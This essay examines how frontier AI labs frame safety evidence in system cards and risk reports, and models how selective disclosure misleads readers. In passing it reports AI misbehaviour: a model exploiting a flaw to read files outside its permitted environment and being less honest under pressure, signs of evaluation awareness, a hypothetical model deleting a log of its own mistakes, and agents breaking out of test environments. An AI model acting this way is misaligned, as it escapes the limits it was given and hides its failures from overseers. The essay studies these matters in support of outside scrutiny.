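# How frontier AI labs frame safety research, and what this does to outside researchers' knowledge

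## What selective framing is and how safety evidence reaches outsiders

Frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general AI models, run or host much of the research on whether their own models are safe. Outside researchers, who study AI safety but do not work for the lab in question, learn of this research largely through documents that the labs write or review. In a typical case, an outside group tests a new model before its release, and the lab summarises the findings in the document it publishes with the model. Most readers see only this summary, so their view of the model depends partly on how the lab chose to present the findings.

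Selective framing means choosing, ordering, wording or comparing true results so that they favour one conclusion. Critics suspect that labs routinely stress the results, and the uses of outside work, that suit their plans for building and releasing models, and play down the rest. Defenders answer that the labs' documents are long and often unflattering, and that some details are too sensitive to publish. The issue matters beyond the reputation of one model or company because these documents make up a large part of the field's epistemic environment, meaning the evidence, summaries, access and incentives that shape researchers' beliefs.

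### Who produces the evidence

Most safety evidence comes from the labs' own staff. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser safeguards, the company ran most of the tests in-house. Lab staff can examine unfinished versions of a model and watch it at work inside the company before release, but they also work for a firm that wants to release it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call this a structural conflict of interest and mention pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early.

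Outside evaluators are organisations that test a lab's models or review its safety claims. Only some charge the lab. The nonprofit METR (2026), for example, assessed Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement. Specialist firms may supply individual tests, as the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics did for two of Anthropic's biology evaluations.

Governments test models themselves. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes two years of government-led testing of leading models, in areas from cyber security to human influence. Brundage and colleagues report that the British institute and its American counterpart found safety problems before models were released, and that the developers then addressed them.

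Academics and independent commentators usually have the least information. According to Brundage and colleagues, most third-party assessment relies on public information and public products. Outsiders can rarely learn from these the exact conditions of a test, or whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding.

### What each document is for

A safety framework is a lab's policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have published one. OpenAI calls its framework the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic calls its the Responsible Scaling Policy. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk without new safeguards. Labs judge later results against the framework, so its wording matters.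 Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, for instance, requires either that models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that AI has caused a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. A model could help researchers a great deal without meeting either condition.

A system card is the document a lab publishes with a model to report the model's abilities, safety tests and safeguards. The card for Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. Anthropic uses its cards to explain whether and how each new model changes the overall assessment in its latest risk report.

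A risk report is a written argument about how much danger comes from a model or from a company's use of models. Anthropic periodically publishes one covering all its models, so someone who reads only the card gets the update without the full argument. Outside evaluators sometimes review these reports. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) used redacted and unredacted drafts to examine the company's case that the risk of sabotage by two of its models was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February 2026 report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion.

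Research papers, from labs and universities alike, are narrower. A paper normally takes one question and gives enough of the method for others to criticise or repeat the work. A company blog post announces something, usually a product. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with software migrations, black-hole physics, speed and price, and takes up safety further down. The June 2026 launch post for Mythos 5 had a short paragraph on alignment, roughly whether a model behaves as its makers intend. In it, Anthropic reported a low level of misaligned behaviour and referred readers to the system card for the rest. That division is sensible, but anyone who reads only the post sees very little safety evidence.

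### One result on its way to the reader

METR's test of Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, shows where these choices arise. It examined how far the model could do or speed up AI research and development. Fast automation of that work is one of the dangers Anthropic's framework covers.

METR had ten business days of access and had to decide what to test. It used three tasks: an open-ended research project, a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly, and a set of conceptual arguments to reason about. The tasks only supplemented its main evidence, much of which came from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a staff member. METR did not set out to verify that the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. In its later test of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) repeated that limit and added that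 it had not tried to assess the model's alignment.

At this stage, Anthropic chose not to run the automated AI research tests it had used on earlier models, because recent models had already passed the highest human scores on many of them. Dropping tests that no longer separate models is reasonable, but it makes the assessment rely more on softer evidence. The company says its most significant ground is the experience of its own staff, who had used Mythos 5.1 extensively and did not find it close to replacing them.

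The next step is deciding which findings to publish, and in how much detail. Anthropic described the model's typical failings as a researcher, such as stating easily checked guesses as facts, but quoted no specific cases. METR also drew on one source of information that it could not disclose. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar complaint about a later card. Anthropic had reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts Mythos 5.2 showed strong internal signs of treating the situation as a test. cheema argued that readers lacked an estimate of how much that awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

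The choice of comparison can shape readers' impressions as much as the choice of results. Anthropic combines many benchmark scores into a single index, on which Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98, against 160.73 for Opus 5 and 159.46 for Mythos 5, with wide and overlapping error ranges. That score is high compared with the trend line for models before Claude Mythos Preview, which came out in April 2026, but ordinary compared with the models released since. Anthropic reported both comparisons and concluded that progress had not sped up further, reasoning that Mythos Preview had raised the trend line once without making it steeper. A writer who wanted to alarm readers could have used the same numbers and led with the comparison to the older trend line.

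In the executive summary, Anthropic rated the risk from automated AI research as low and described the model's ability to speed up such work as in line with current trends. It gave METR's outside test one sentence, writing that METR "produced findings consistent with this assessment." That is fair on the main point, since METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But METR also expected the model to speed up researchers noticeably, and it found that the result on the training competition was consistent with an above-trend rise in specific abilities relevant to AI research. METR qualified the competition finding because Anthropic might have trained the model on similar tasks and because the model fell below expert level on the other two tasks. These details appear in METR's words on page 40 of the card, but not in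 the summary.

Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for measuring or analysing a system's properties and "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true. METR did an evaluation. The words "consistent with this assessment" are accurate, but a hurried reader could easily take them to mean verification.

Anthropic had used nearly the same words in June in its system card for Mythos 5. It wrote that the model's abilities were on the expected trend line and described METR's testing as consistent with that conclusion. METR (2026) had judged its results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, but it had also reported that its tasks, which included 38 of its hardest software problems, could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do.

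The headlines also carry bad news. In the same executive summary for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", called the model less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors, and disclosed that the model had exploited a flaw during an outside test to read files beyond its permitted environment.

Finally, labs can remove material before it reaches the public. METR drafted its summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text, though the terms of such arrangements vary between agreements. Labs also redact their own documents, removing passages before publication. Anthropic based its judgement about automated research partly on internal measures of how fast its work is accelerating, and it cut many of those from the public risk report as sensitive. Reviewers may see more than the public. For its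 review of a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received a version with five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public one. In its risk update for Mythos Preview, Anthropic committed to asking those who saw the redacted text whether the cuts were appropriate. Everyone else has to rely on what those reviewers are willing and able to report.

A finding can also be out of date by the time it reaches outsiders. The summary that METR (2026) posted with the release of Mythos 5.2 on November 9 gave its observations as of September 23. By the release, METR had completed a separate assessment of AI research at Anthropic, based on much more internal information, and it directed readers there. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) disputed Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed the threshold, citing METR's newer estimate that AI was speeding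 up the company's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as three.

### Selective framing and its neighbours

A hypothetical example shows how selective framing differs from the things people confuse it with. An evaluator gives a model 50 short tasks and 50 long ones, and checks whether it deletes a log of its own mistakes. The model deletes the log in 2 of the short tasks and 15 of the long ones.

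If the lab writes that the model deleted the log in 2 of 50 long tasks, that is falsification, because the statement is untrue. If the lab stops the evaluator from publishing and omits the test from its own documents, that is suppression, and readers do not even know what to ask about. Selective framing would be to report only that outside testers saw the model delete its log in 4% of short tasks, half the rate of its predecessor. Every word may be true, but readers still get the wrong idea of the model. An ordinary summary would say that the model deleted the log in 17 of 100 tasks, with nearly all the deletions in long tasks. It would omit the prompts, scoring rules and many other details, but nobody who went on to read the full study would feel misled.

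The best practical test for selective framing is probably whether reading the full study would change a careful reader's mind, though careful readers will sometimes disagree about the answer. Framing can be selective without intent, since a stock phrase copied from the last system card can mislead as much as a deliberate plan. The boundary between selective framing and suppression is not sharp, because leaving out an unwelcome result looks more like suppression the harder that result is to find elsewhere.

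Anthropic's sentence about the Mythos 5.1 test is a borderline case. The full text supports what the sentence says about automation, but it also reports an above-trend result that the summary doesn't hint at, and gives reasons not to give that result too much weight. The result was not suppressed, since the full text is in the same document as the summary.

### Where the two sides part

Part of the disagreement is about who controls publication. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. They still want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors, so the dispute is more about what a lab may change in a draft than whether it may read one.

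Critics also object to how labs credit outside research. A lab may cite a study because it learned something from it, or because an independent name makes the lab's conclusion look stronger. Critics think the second reason crowds out the first, and that labs give less prominence to findings that count against their plans than to findings that support them. In response, labs can cite outside discoveries that they have published and acted on.

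It is easier to check whether summaries match the studies behind them, at least when the evaluator publishes its own text. But a few mismatches would not prove a slant, because every summary leaves things out. Critics charge that unwelcome results are left out more often than welcome ones. Outsiders have trouble testing that, because they cannot count results they never saw and often lack the context to judge the ones they did see. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on how fully they gave such context, from 0 for nothing to 2 for a comprehensive account. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, 0.35 for the access and resources they had, and 0.15 for how they were chosen and paid. The sample included reports by METR, Apollo Research and the British government's institute, so labs are not the only evaluators whose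 reports lack this context.

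## How a selection of true results can mislead a careful reader

When readers see only some of the results, how far they are misled depends largely on what they know about the rest. Suppose a safety method, such as training models not to hide their mistakes, either helps or does not, and a reader starts out thinking the two equally likely. Each study of the method favours it with probability 0.6 if it helps and 0.4 if it does not. Researchers run 20 studies, of which 8 favour the method and 12 do not.

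The reader updates by Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence comes in. They multiply the odds that the method helps by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, for every favourable result, and by 0.4/0.6, or 2/3, for every unfavourable one, so that one result of each kind cancels out. Starting from odds of 1:

- All twenty results give odds of 1.5⁸ × (2/3)¹² = 1.5⁻⁴ ≈ 0.198, which is a probability of 0.198/1.198 ≈ 0.165.
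- The 8 favourable results alone give odds of 1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6, which is a probability of 25.6/26.6 ≈ 0.962.

The full record has eight favourable results in twenty, which is the average for a method that does nothing, so the method probably does not help. But if someone receives only those eight genuine results, takes them for the whole record and does the arithmetic correctly, they will end up 96% sure that the method works.

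A reader who knows that there were twenty studies can undo the selection without seeing the other twelve. If the sender passes on every favourable result, the missing ones must be unfavourable, and the reader gets back to 0.165. The right conclusion from the same 8 results varies enormously with the number of studies behind them:

| Studies run | Unfavourable results left out | Probability that the method helps |
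|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.962 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.835 |
| 16 | 8 | 0.500 |
| 20 | 12 | 0.165 |
| 24 | 16 | 0.038 |

Merely suspecting that some studies went unreported can be enough to correct most of the error. A reader who thinks it equally likely that there were eight studies or twenty should end up at about 0.22, much closer to the truth than to 0.962. This is because a method that works would produce eight favourable results in eight studies only about 1.7% of the time, whereas a method that doesn't work would produce eight in twenty about 18% of the time.

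To correct for this selection, a reader needs some idea of how many studies there were and how the sender chose among them. Studies also differ in size and quality, so a count alone would allow only a partial correction. Labs' safety frameworks give outsiders a rough list of the dangers on which to expect results. No such list exists for a lab's exploratory work, and outsiders do not know how much safety research a lab leaves unpublished.

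### Passing on other people's honest results

The sender in this example need not have run any of the studies. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models "selective sharing", in which a sender runs no studies but passes on selected work by independent scientists. Its historical case is the American tobacco industry, whose research committee sent a pamphlet to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers in 1954. The pamphlet emphasised research favourable to smoking and questioned the rest.

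In the model, scientists choose between two actions, such as two medical treatments. Action A succeeds half the time, and everyone knows it. Action B is slightly better, with a success rate of 0.5 + ε, but the scientists know only that its rate is either 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief that B is better. In every round, those who lean towards B try it n times, while those who lean towards A use A, which teaches them nothing new. Scientists then update their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to.

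As with the twenty studies, a result with s successes and f failures multiplies the odds that B is better by ((0.5 + ε)/(0.5 − ε)) raised to the power s − f. With ε at 0.1 and one trial per study, a success again multiplies the odds by 1.5 and a failure by 2/3.

The model also includes policy makers and a propagandist. The policy makers run no trials and start out sceptical of B, with a degree of belief between 0 and 0.5. Each of them listens to a fixed number of scientists. The propagandist sees every scientist's results and, to make the policy makers prefer A, sends them only the results in which B did badly. The propagandist cannot invent data or influence the scientists.

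In many of the simulations, the scientists all became more than 99% sure of the truth while the policy makers became nearly certain of the opposite. Without the propagandist, the policy makers lagged only slightly behind the scientists.

The propagandist relies on honest studies whose results are misleading by chance. If B succeeds 55% of the time and each study has ten trials, about 26% of studies will have more failures than successes. Twenty scientists testing B would produce about five such studies per round. With 100 trials per study the share falls to about 13%, and with 1,000 it is less than one in a thousand. Weatherall and colleagues accordingly found that policy makers were better protected when studies were large, when the difference between the two actions was large, and when they listened to more scientists. Adding scientists to the field often made things worse if each policy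 maker still listened to the same number, because the propagandist then had more misleading results to pass on.

The length of the scientific debate mattered too. In each round, on average, the scientists' reports raised a policy maker's belief in B and what the propagandist sent lowered it. If the propagandist's effect was larger, a longer debate lowered the belief further. So when studies were small and the actions differed only slightly, policy makers did better if the scientists were all connected to one another and agreed quickly.

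Weatherall and colleagues also let the propagandist run studies and publish only those that make action B look worse. The best tactic was always to make each study as small as possible. Suppose B succeeds 55% of the time and the propagandist can run 1,000 trials. A propagandist who runs them as one study will almost certainly find that B is better and have nothing to publish, while one who runs 1,000 single-trial studies can publish about 450 failures. Even so, relaying other people's results was often more effective, especially in a large field working on a hard problem, since it takes few resources and carries less risk of exposure.

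The sender doesn't have to intend any harm, either. In another version, a journalist tried to be fair by reporting one result for each side in every round. The policy makers still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than if the journalist had picked two results at random, and never faster.

The assumption of noisy evidence fits much AI safety testing, such as METR's three-task test of Mythos 5.1, where honest researchers will get results that point both ways. It fits less well when a single case can establish a finding. Once a model has read files outside its permitted environment, no number of uneventful runs will show that it can't. The propagandist also never passes on bad news, whereas Anthropic reported that incident in its executive summary. Since labs run most of their own tests, they often more closely resemble the version of the propagandist who produces the studies.

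The policy makers in the model are also more naive than most readers of a system card. They never wonder why one source sends only failures, and they count a study twice if they receive it twice. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist had less influence but the general pattern remained. They suggested that readers might discount filtered evidence, but warned that some reasonable-looking ways of discounting unreliable sources can split a community into permanently opposed camps. Outsiders who respond to selective framing by ignoring everything a lab publishes would lose much of the available evidence.

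### Supporting researchers who already agree

A company can also bias the evidence before any results exist. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how this happened with drugs for irregular heartbeats. Many heart attacks begin with an irregular heartbeat, so some cardiologists expected suppressing it to save lives. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who proposed the idea, warned that the drugs might be dangerous, and the Harvard team judged them by whether patients died. Other researchers, such as Joel Morganroth, measured whether heartbeats became regular, which took days or weeks instead of years.

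Drug companies funded the researchers who used the faster measure. With the money, they published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and their measure gradually became the default. When one of them, Robert Winkle, noticed potentially deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. In 1989, a large randomised trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands.

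Morganroth advocated the same methods before and after receiving industry money, so the funding did not change his mind. Holman and Bruner argue that industry funding can bias a field even if no one in it is corrupt, provided that researchers disagree about methods, productive researchers gain influence, and companies can choose whom to support.

One test of the argument used simulated communities of twenty researchers. Giving the drug succeeds 45% of the time and withholding it succeeds 50%, but each researcher's methods make both options look somewhat better or worse than they are. Industry pays for extra trials by any researcher whose methods inflate the drug's apparent success rate by more than a set margin, which is three percentage points in the main simulations. The extra trials sway colleagues directly. They also make newcomers more likely to pick up the same methods, because newcomers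 tend to learn from productive researchers.

The simulated community could reach a wrong conclusion even without industry money if its researchers used different methods. Industry funding made this considerably more likely, and more funding made the problem worse. When all researchers used equally accurate methods, funding had no such effect because industry had nobody to favour.

An independent funder did not necessarily help. If it rewarded the most productive researchers, it gave more money to those whom industry had already made productive, and the community became even less reliable. Accuracy improved significantly when the funder ignored industry-paid trials in judging productivity, but Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, doubted that a real agency could tell which work industry had paid for.

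They also objected that the simulated industry knew in advance how each researcher's methods would turn out, which no real funder does. In their own model, the funder had to learn from experience whom to support among 100 scientists. The funder still disrupted the consensus, and could reverse it when methods varied a lot. Adding a second funder that chose scientists at random counteracted much of the damage. They noted that most real proposals for such lotteries call for screening applications for quality first.

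Oostrom (2024) compared trials that tested the same drug against the same alternatives and found that the drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer or marketer sponsored the trial. This figure does not separate industrial selection from other causes, such as failed trials going unpublished. But reviews cited by Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto found that industry-sponsored studies were at least as well conducted as independent ones and still favoured sponsors more often, as one would expect if the bias does not come from fraud or sloppy work.

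AI safety has the conditions for industrial selection. Researchers disagree about methods, with some studying a model's internal workings and others its behaviour. Labs can give out jobs, grants and access to unreleased models, and many outside evaluators depend on that access. Like the fast heartbeat measure, METR's ten business days of testing Mythos 5.1 had to stand in for months of use. A lab that favoured short tests only to save money could still leave the field poor at finding problems that develop slowly.

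The simulated industry, however, wants one answer and supports only researchers who are likely to reach it. A real lab wants to sell its model, but it also has reasons to find out whether the model is dangerous, since a serious failure would hurt the company too. Anthropic, for example, has given access to METR, which has publicly criticized one of Anthropic's risk reports. But a single relationship cannot show how labs generally choose which researchers to work with. Testing for industrial selection would require knowing which researchers asked for support or access and were refused.

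### Why silence should reveal bad news, and when it does not

The readers discussed so far have mostly taken what they were given at face value. Economists have studied readers who know that the sender has an interest, and their basic result is surprisingly optimistic. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a closed box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may keep quiet or be vague, but may not lie. The buyer can check any claim for free after the sale.

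If the seller says that there are at least six apples in the box, the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said at least seven. By the same reasoning, if the seller says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty. Sellers who foresee this will state the true number, since any vaguer claim makes buyers assume the worst. All the information therefore comes out without a law requiring it.

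*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) similarly proves that a salesman who can conceal any of his data about a product, but not misreport it, cannot make the product look better than it is to a buyer who understands his strategy. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he will never choose a report that makes the product look worse than it is. The buyer must be right on average, so any overestimates would have to be balanced by underestimates. Since the salesman never allows underestimates, there can be no overestimates either.

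In the twenty-study example, a reader who knows the total will count every missing result as unfavourable, because a sender with twelve favourable results would hurt their own case by showing only eight.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts, like anyone who reads only the summary of a long document. The salesman reports the most favourable facts that fit, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. This assumption only partly protects readers. Suppose a summary has room for eight results and lists eight favourable ones from twenty studies. A sensible reader can infer only that at least eight were favourable, and should put the probability that the method helps at about 0.63, which is far below the naive 0.962 but still far above the 0.165 that the full record supports.

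Full disclosure depends on readers knowing how much the sender knows. Milgrom acknowledged that the buyer in his model can in effect verify the claim "I have reported everything I know." He suggested making the number of facts uncertain, but did not pursue the idea. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the share price but not future earnings. One explanation is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding something or has nothing to report.

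The apple example shows how this lets sellers hide bad news. Suppose every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and the seller has a three-in-four chance of having counted. Sellers who have not counted must stay silent, and their boxes hold 50 apples on average. Sellers who have counted 33 apples or fewer can hide among them. A silent seller is then about equally likely to be one who hasn't counted or one who has, and the boxes in the second group hold about 17 apples on average. Buyers should therefore expect about 33 apples from a silent seller, so only sellers who have counted 34 or more do better by saying so. Even if buyers were 96% sure that the seller had counted, sellers would still keep quiet about roughly the worst sixth of counted boxes.

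The assumption that senders do not lie fits the dispute over AI labs fairly well, because critics object mainly to what labs leave out and how they present the rest. The assumption that anyone can easily check a claim does not fit, because few outsiders can repeat a test on an unreleased model or inspect how a lab uses one internally.

Readers can't always tell whether a lab is withholding results. Anthropic said that it had not run its older automated research tests on Mythos 5.1, so readers of that system card knew there were no scores to withhold. When a card simply leaves out a test, readers cannot tell whether the lab skipped it or ran it and disliked the outcome. When a lab says that it has cut something, readers know that it holds more, but they still shouldn't assume the worst, because it may have good commercial or security reasons to keep a favourable number private. Dye similarly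 set aside information that could affect a firm's earnings, because there are obvious reasons to keep it secret. A list of the tests a lab ran, even without the results, would make its omissions much easier to interpret.

### Choosing the test in advance

A sender who must publish every result can still gain by choosing what to test, even when the audience is rational and knows what the sender is doing. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to be right. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and must report its full outcome.

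Suppose that 30 of 100 defendants are guilty and 70 are innocent. The judge would acquit everyone without an investigation and convict only the 30 guilty defendants after a perfect one. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones, and clears the other 40. Someone it incriminates is therefore guilty with probability 0.5, which is just enough to convict. The judge convicts 60 of the 100, knowing that only 30 are guilty.

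The judge reasons correctly. The probability of guilt is one half after an incriminating outcome and zero after a clearing one. Weighted by how often each occurs, these average 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, the judge's starting estimate. Averaged over the possible outcomes, a rational audience's belief always equals its starting belief, so the sender can gain only by moving people's beliefs far enough to change their decisions. A lenient safety test for AI models could do the same. If it passed every safe model and some unsafe ones, a regulator who approved any model at least 50% likely to be safe could approve unsafe models along with the safe ones.

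A plan this finely tuned can fail if the judge's starting belief is slightly different. If the judge believed that only 25% of defendants were guilty, the same incriminating outcome would raise the probability of guilt to about 0.44, and the judge would acquit everyone. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal, 2025) studies a prosecutor who does not know the judge's starting belief and has to plan for that uncertainty. Labs are in a similar position, since they write for regulators, customers and researchers who start from very different views.

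Labs choose many of their own tests, as the model assumes. Its assumption of commitment is harder to meet, because the sender must fix the investigation beforehand and cannot hide or distort what it finds. Kamenica and Gentzkow think this is realistic where the law or an institution enforces it. Leading medical journals, for instance, consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it publicly before enrolling anyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that letting the sender conceal results doesn't change the outcome, as long as the audience knows which investigation took place and can verify whatever the sender reveals. The audience then treats silence as bad news, as it does with the apples.

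Safety frameworks commit labs to looking for certain dangers, but much more loosely than registering a trial would. Anthropic, for instance, was free to drop its older automated research tests. The low scores that Staufer and colleagues gave to evaluation reports suggest that readers also often can't see enough of a test's design to correct for it.

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender can never gain more from a rational audience than by committing in advance to a test and reporting whatever it finds. This limit does not apply to a reader who takes eight favourable results for the whole record, because that reader is wrong about how the sender chose them. It also matters whether the reader has to make a yes-or-no decision. A regulator who must approve or reject a model is like the judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, and a well-chosen test can change the decision. A researcher who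 only wants to estimate the risk, and who knows how the lab designed its test, will learn less than they would from a better test, but their estimates will still be right on average.

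## The case that labs bend the evidence, by design or by incentive

Critics who believe that labs select their safety evidence disagree about why. Some think lab leaders deliberately shape the public picture because they want to win the race to build more powerful AI. Others think most people at the labs say what they sincerely believe, but that working there has skewed their beliefs. If the labs know more than they admit, outside researchers need to find out what they know. But if the labs have also misled themselves, even a full account of their private views would be too optimistic.

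### Frame control as a strategy

People who make the strategic version of the argument expect the leading labs to have AI that outdoes people at hacking, programming and mathematics within about two years, if they do not already. Governments and companies will want that power. Lab leaders can see this coming better than almost anyone because they know about models that the public does not. Each leader probably also believes the world will be safer if their own company gets there first, though one critic who makes this argument admits that this last step is speculation.

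A leader who believed all this would have good reason to build as fast as possible while trying to look slightly more open than they had to be. They would avoid falsifying data or lying to Congress, since exposure could ruin the company. They would prefer tactics they could defend if caught, such as leaving an important item out of a report or publishing it at a convenient moment. They might also set a narrow scope for an outside evaluation, which the critics call scope control, or steer how the public understands the results, which the critics call frame control.

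The same critic gives an example of how this could work. In 2026, groups of AI agents broke out of labs' test environments. The critic thinks there is about a 50% chance that OpenAI and Anthropic will prevent another breakout for a year or so through better security alone. The labs could then report the number of incidents accurately but present the quiet year as progress in making models better behaved.

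This argument uses leaders' motives as evidence of their conduct. It gives a reason why a certain kind of leader would frame evidence selectively, but little evidence that the actual leaders are of that kind. Ordinary openness also cannot count against the argument, because a leader following the supposed strategy would try to look open.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan's *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) gives a further reason for caution. Researchers have seldom tested the common explanation of corporate wrongdoing, in which managers are "amoral calculators" who weigh the gains from breaking a rule against the likely penalty. Vaughan cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, in which only two showed a careful weighing of costs and benefits. Some companies do fit the description. Ford executives, for example, compared in writing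 the cost of redesigning the Pinto with a monetary value for the lives that would be lost with the existing design. Similar documents from an AI lab would make the strategic version much more convincing.

### Trusting only costly signals

The critics want outsiders to stop giving labs credit for things that cost little, such as thoughtful essays, vaguely worded petitions and admissions that the company could do better. Outsiders should trust only actions that would be hard to explain if the lab were not acting in good faith. The critic who described the quiet year also listed some actions of this kind, roughly from the most to the least convincing, and estimated the chance that at least one frontier lab would take each of them within a year. The list included:

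| Action by a lab | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| Consistently support a US bill to pause AI development within three years, conditional on an international agreement | 1% |
| Give up the right to approve what outside evaluators publish | 10% |
| Publish an account of an incident before an outsider discovers it | 20% |
| Back a law that would hurt its business and that it had publicly opposed | 40% |
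| Support the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress | 60% |

Bayes' rule shows why this proposal is partly right. Suppose a reader thinks a lab is equally likely to be acting in good or bad faith. If 95% of good-faith labs and 90% of bad-faith labs would publish a reassuring essay, reading one should raise the reader's probability of good faith only from 50% to 51%. If 20% of good-faith labs but only 2% of bad-faith labs would give up approval rights, seeing a lab do so should raise that probability from 50% to 91%.

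With the same numbers, though, if a lab keeps its approval rights, the reader's estimate should fall only to 45%, because most good-faith labs would keep them too. A sacrifice that bad-faith labs would rarely make is strong evidence of good faith, but its absence is a weak reason for distrust, especially if the critic thinks it has a 1% chance of happening at any lab.

The critics also want evaluators to refuse work in which the lab sets the scope and the evaluator isn't allowed to disclose the limits. A narrow scope can be sensible, and METR disclosed one when it told readers that it had not tried to assess the alignment of Claude Opus 5.5. If the limits are secret, readers may assume that an evaluator who mentions no problem looked for one. But if evaluators refuse such work, the public loses whatever the restricted test would have found, and the lab may hire a less demanding evaluator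 unless the good ones all follow the same rule.

A harsher public could also punish the most open lab. The same critic concedes that OpenAI and Anthropic disclose more than Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, and that pressure on these two could make them more secretive. Suppose two labs each have ten safety failures in a year, and one discloses eight while the other discloses two. Critics who react to every disclosed failure will attack the more open lab four times as often, although the two are equally safe.

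A lab deciding whether to admit a failure will also consider how likely it is to be found out. If outsiders discover one hidden failure in ten, silence harms the lab less on average unless exposure would do more than ten times as much harm as a confession. Critics can shift that calculation by going easier on failures that a lab reports itself. They can also mark down labs that publish no safety framework or incident reports, as the critic recommends. General hostility towards labs would not reward disclosure or penalise silence.

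### Pressures inside the labs

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argued in August 2026 that the labs badly distort how their own safety researchers reason. In his account, this happens without anyone needing to plan a deception, because researchers at a lab have an incentive to do work that makes models more capable or that can go into a product. They have little reason to think hard about how a method that works today might fail on far more powerful systems. They also come to believe that it is good for their company to go faster and win, an attitude Gao thinks is especially bad at Anthropic.

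Gao also described subtler habits among lab researchers. They trust what they can see in current models far more than abstract arguments. They find it easy to justify tiny changes to big projects, so they neglect more ambitious ideas. They also overrate what people inside the labs know and underrate outside work.

Hiring can skew a company's views even if nobody changes their mind. The essay *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* describes a hypothetical project with a 10% chance of destroying the world. Suppose five applicants honestly estimate that risk at 2%, 6%, 10%, 14% and 18%, which average to the correct 10%. If the company ends up with only the applicants whose estimates are below 8%, its staff's average estimate will be 4%. This resembles industrial selection, except that the company selects for beliefs about risk instead of research methods.

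The essay also suggests that a company might keep its teams apart so that no one has enough information to recognise a danger. Gao replied that selective hiring was very real at OpenAI. He said that many people who worry about human extinction refuse to join, and that those who care a lot often leave because of the stress. He thought that keeping information separate mattered little. He said that people's choice of work depended heavily on whether it would improve capabilities or prevent an embarrassing failure in a current product. He thought this was probably why so much "alignment" work concerned the latest model instead of the far more powerful systems that might follow.

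An incentive gives readers a reason to check for distorted judgement and a guess about the direction of any errors, but it does not show that there is any distortion. Labs also have reasons to find dangers before their customers do, and their critics have incentives too. Gao therefore proposed looking at what lab employees get wrong. In his experience, the typical employee often underestimates both how fast AI will improve and how alarming its alignment failures will be.

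This is a better test than counting incentives, but it needs a comparison group. One person replied that plenty of people outside the labs had also underestimated progress. If insiders and outsiders were equally wrong, we would learn nothing about labs from the error. A fair test would have both groups forecast the same events in advance, and would allow for insiders having more information, which should make their forecasts better.

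Another reply pointed out that lab employees could just as easily accuse their critics of distorted thinking, and that it was hard to say who was right. Gao agreed that the forums where many critics write have distortions too, roughly in the opposite direction, though he considered the forums much closer to sane. He advised people to spend time in both places and try to correct for both. Someone else objected that the truth need not lie in the middle, and that people can easily see themselves as moderate by choosing which two extremes to compare themselves with.

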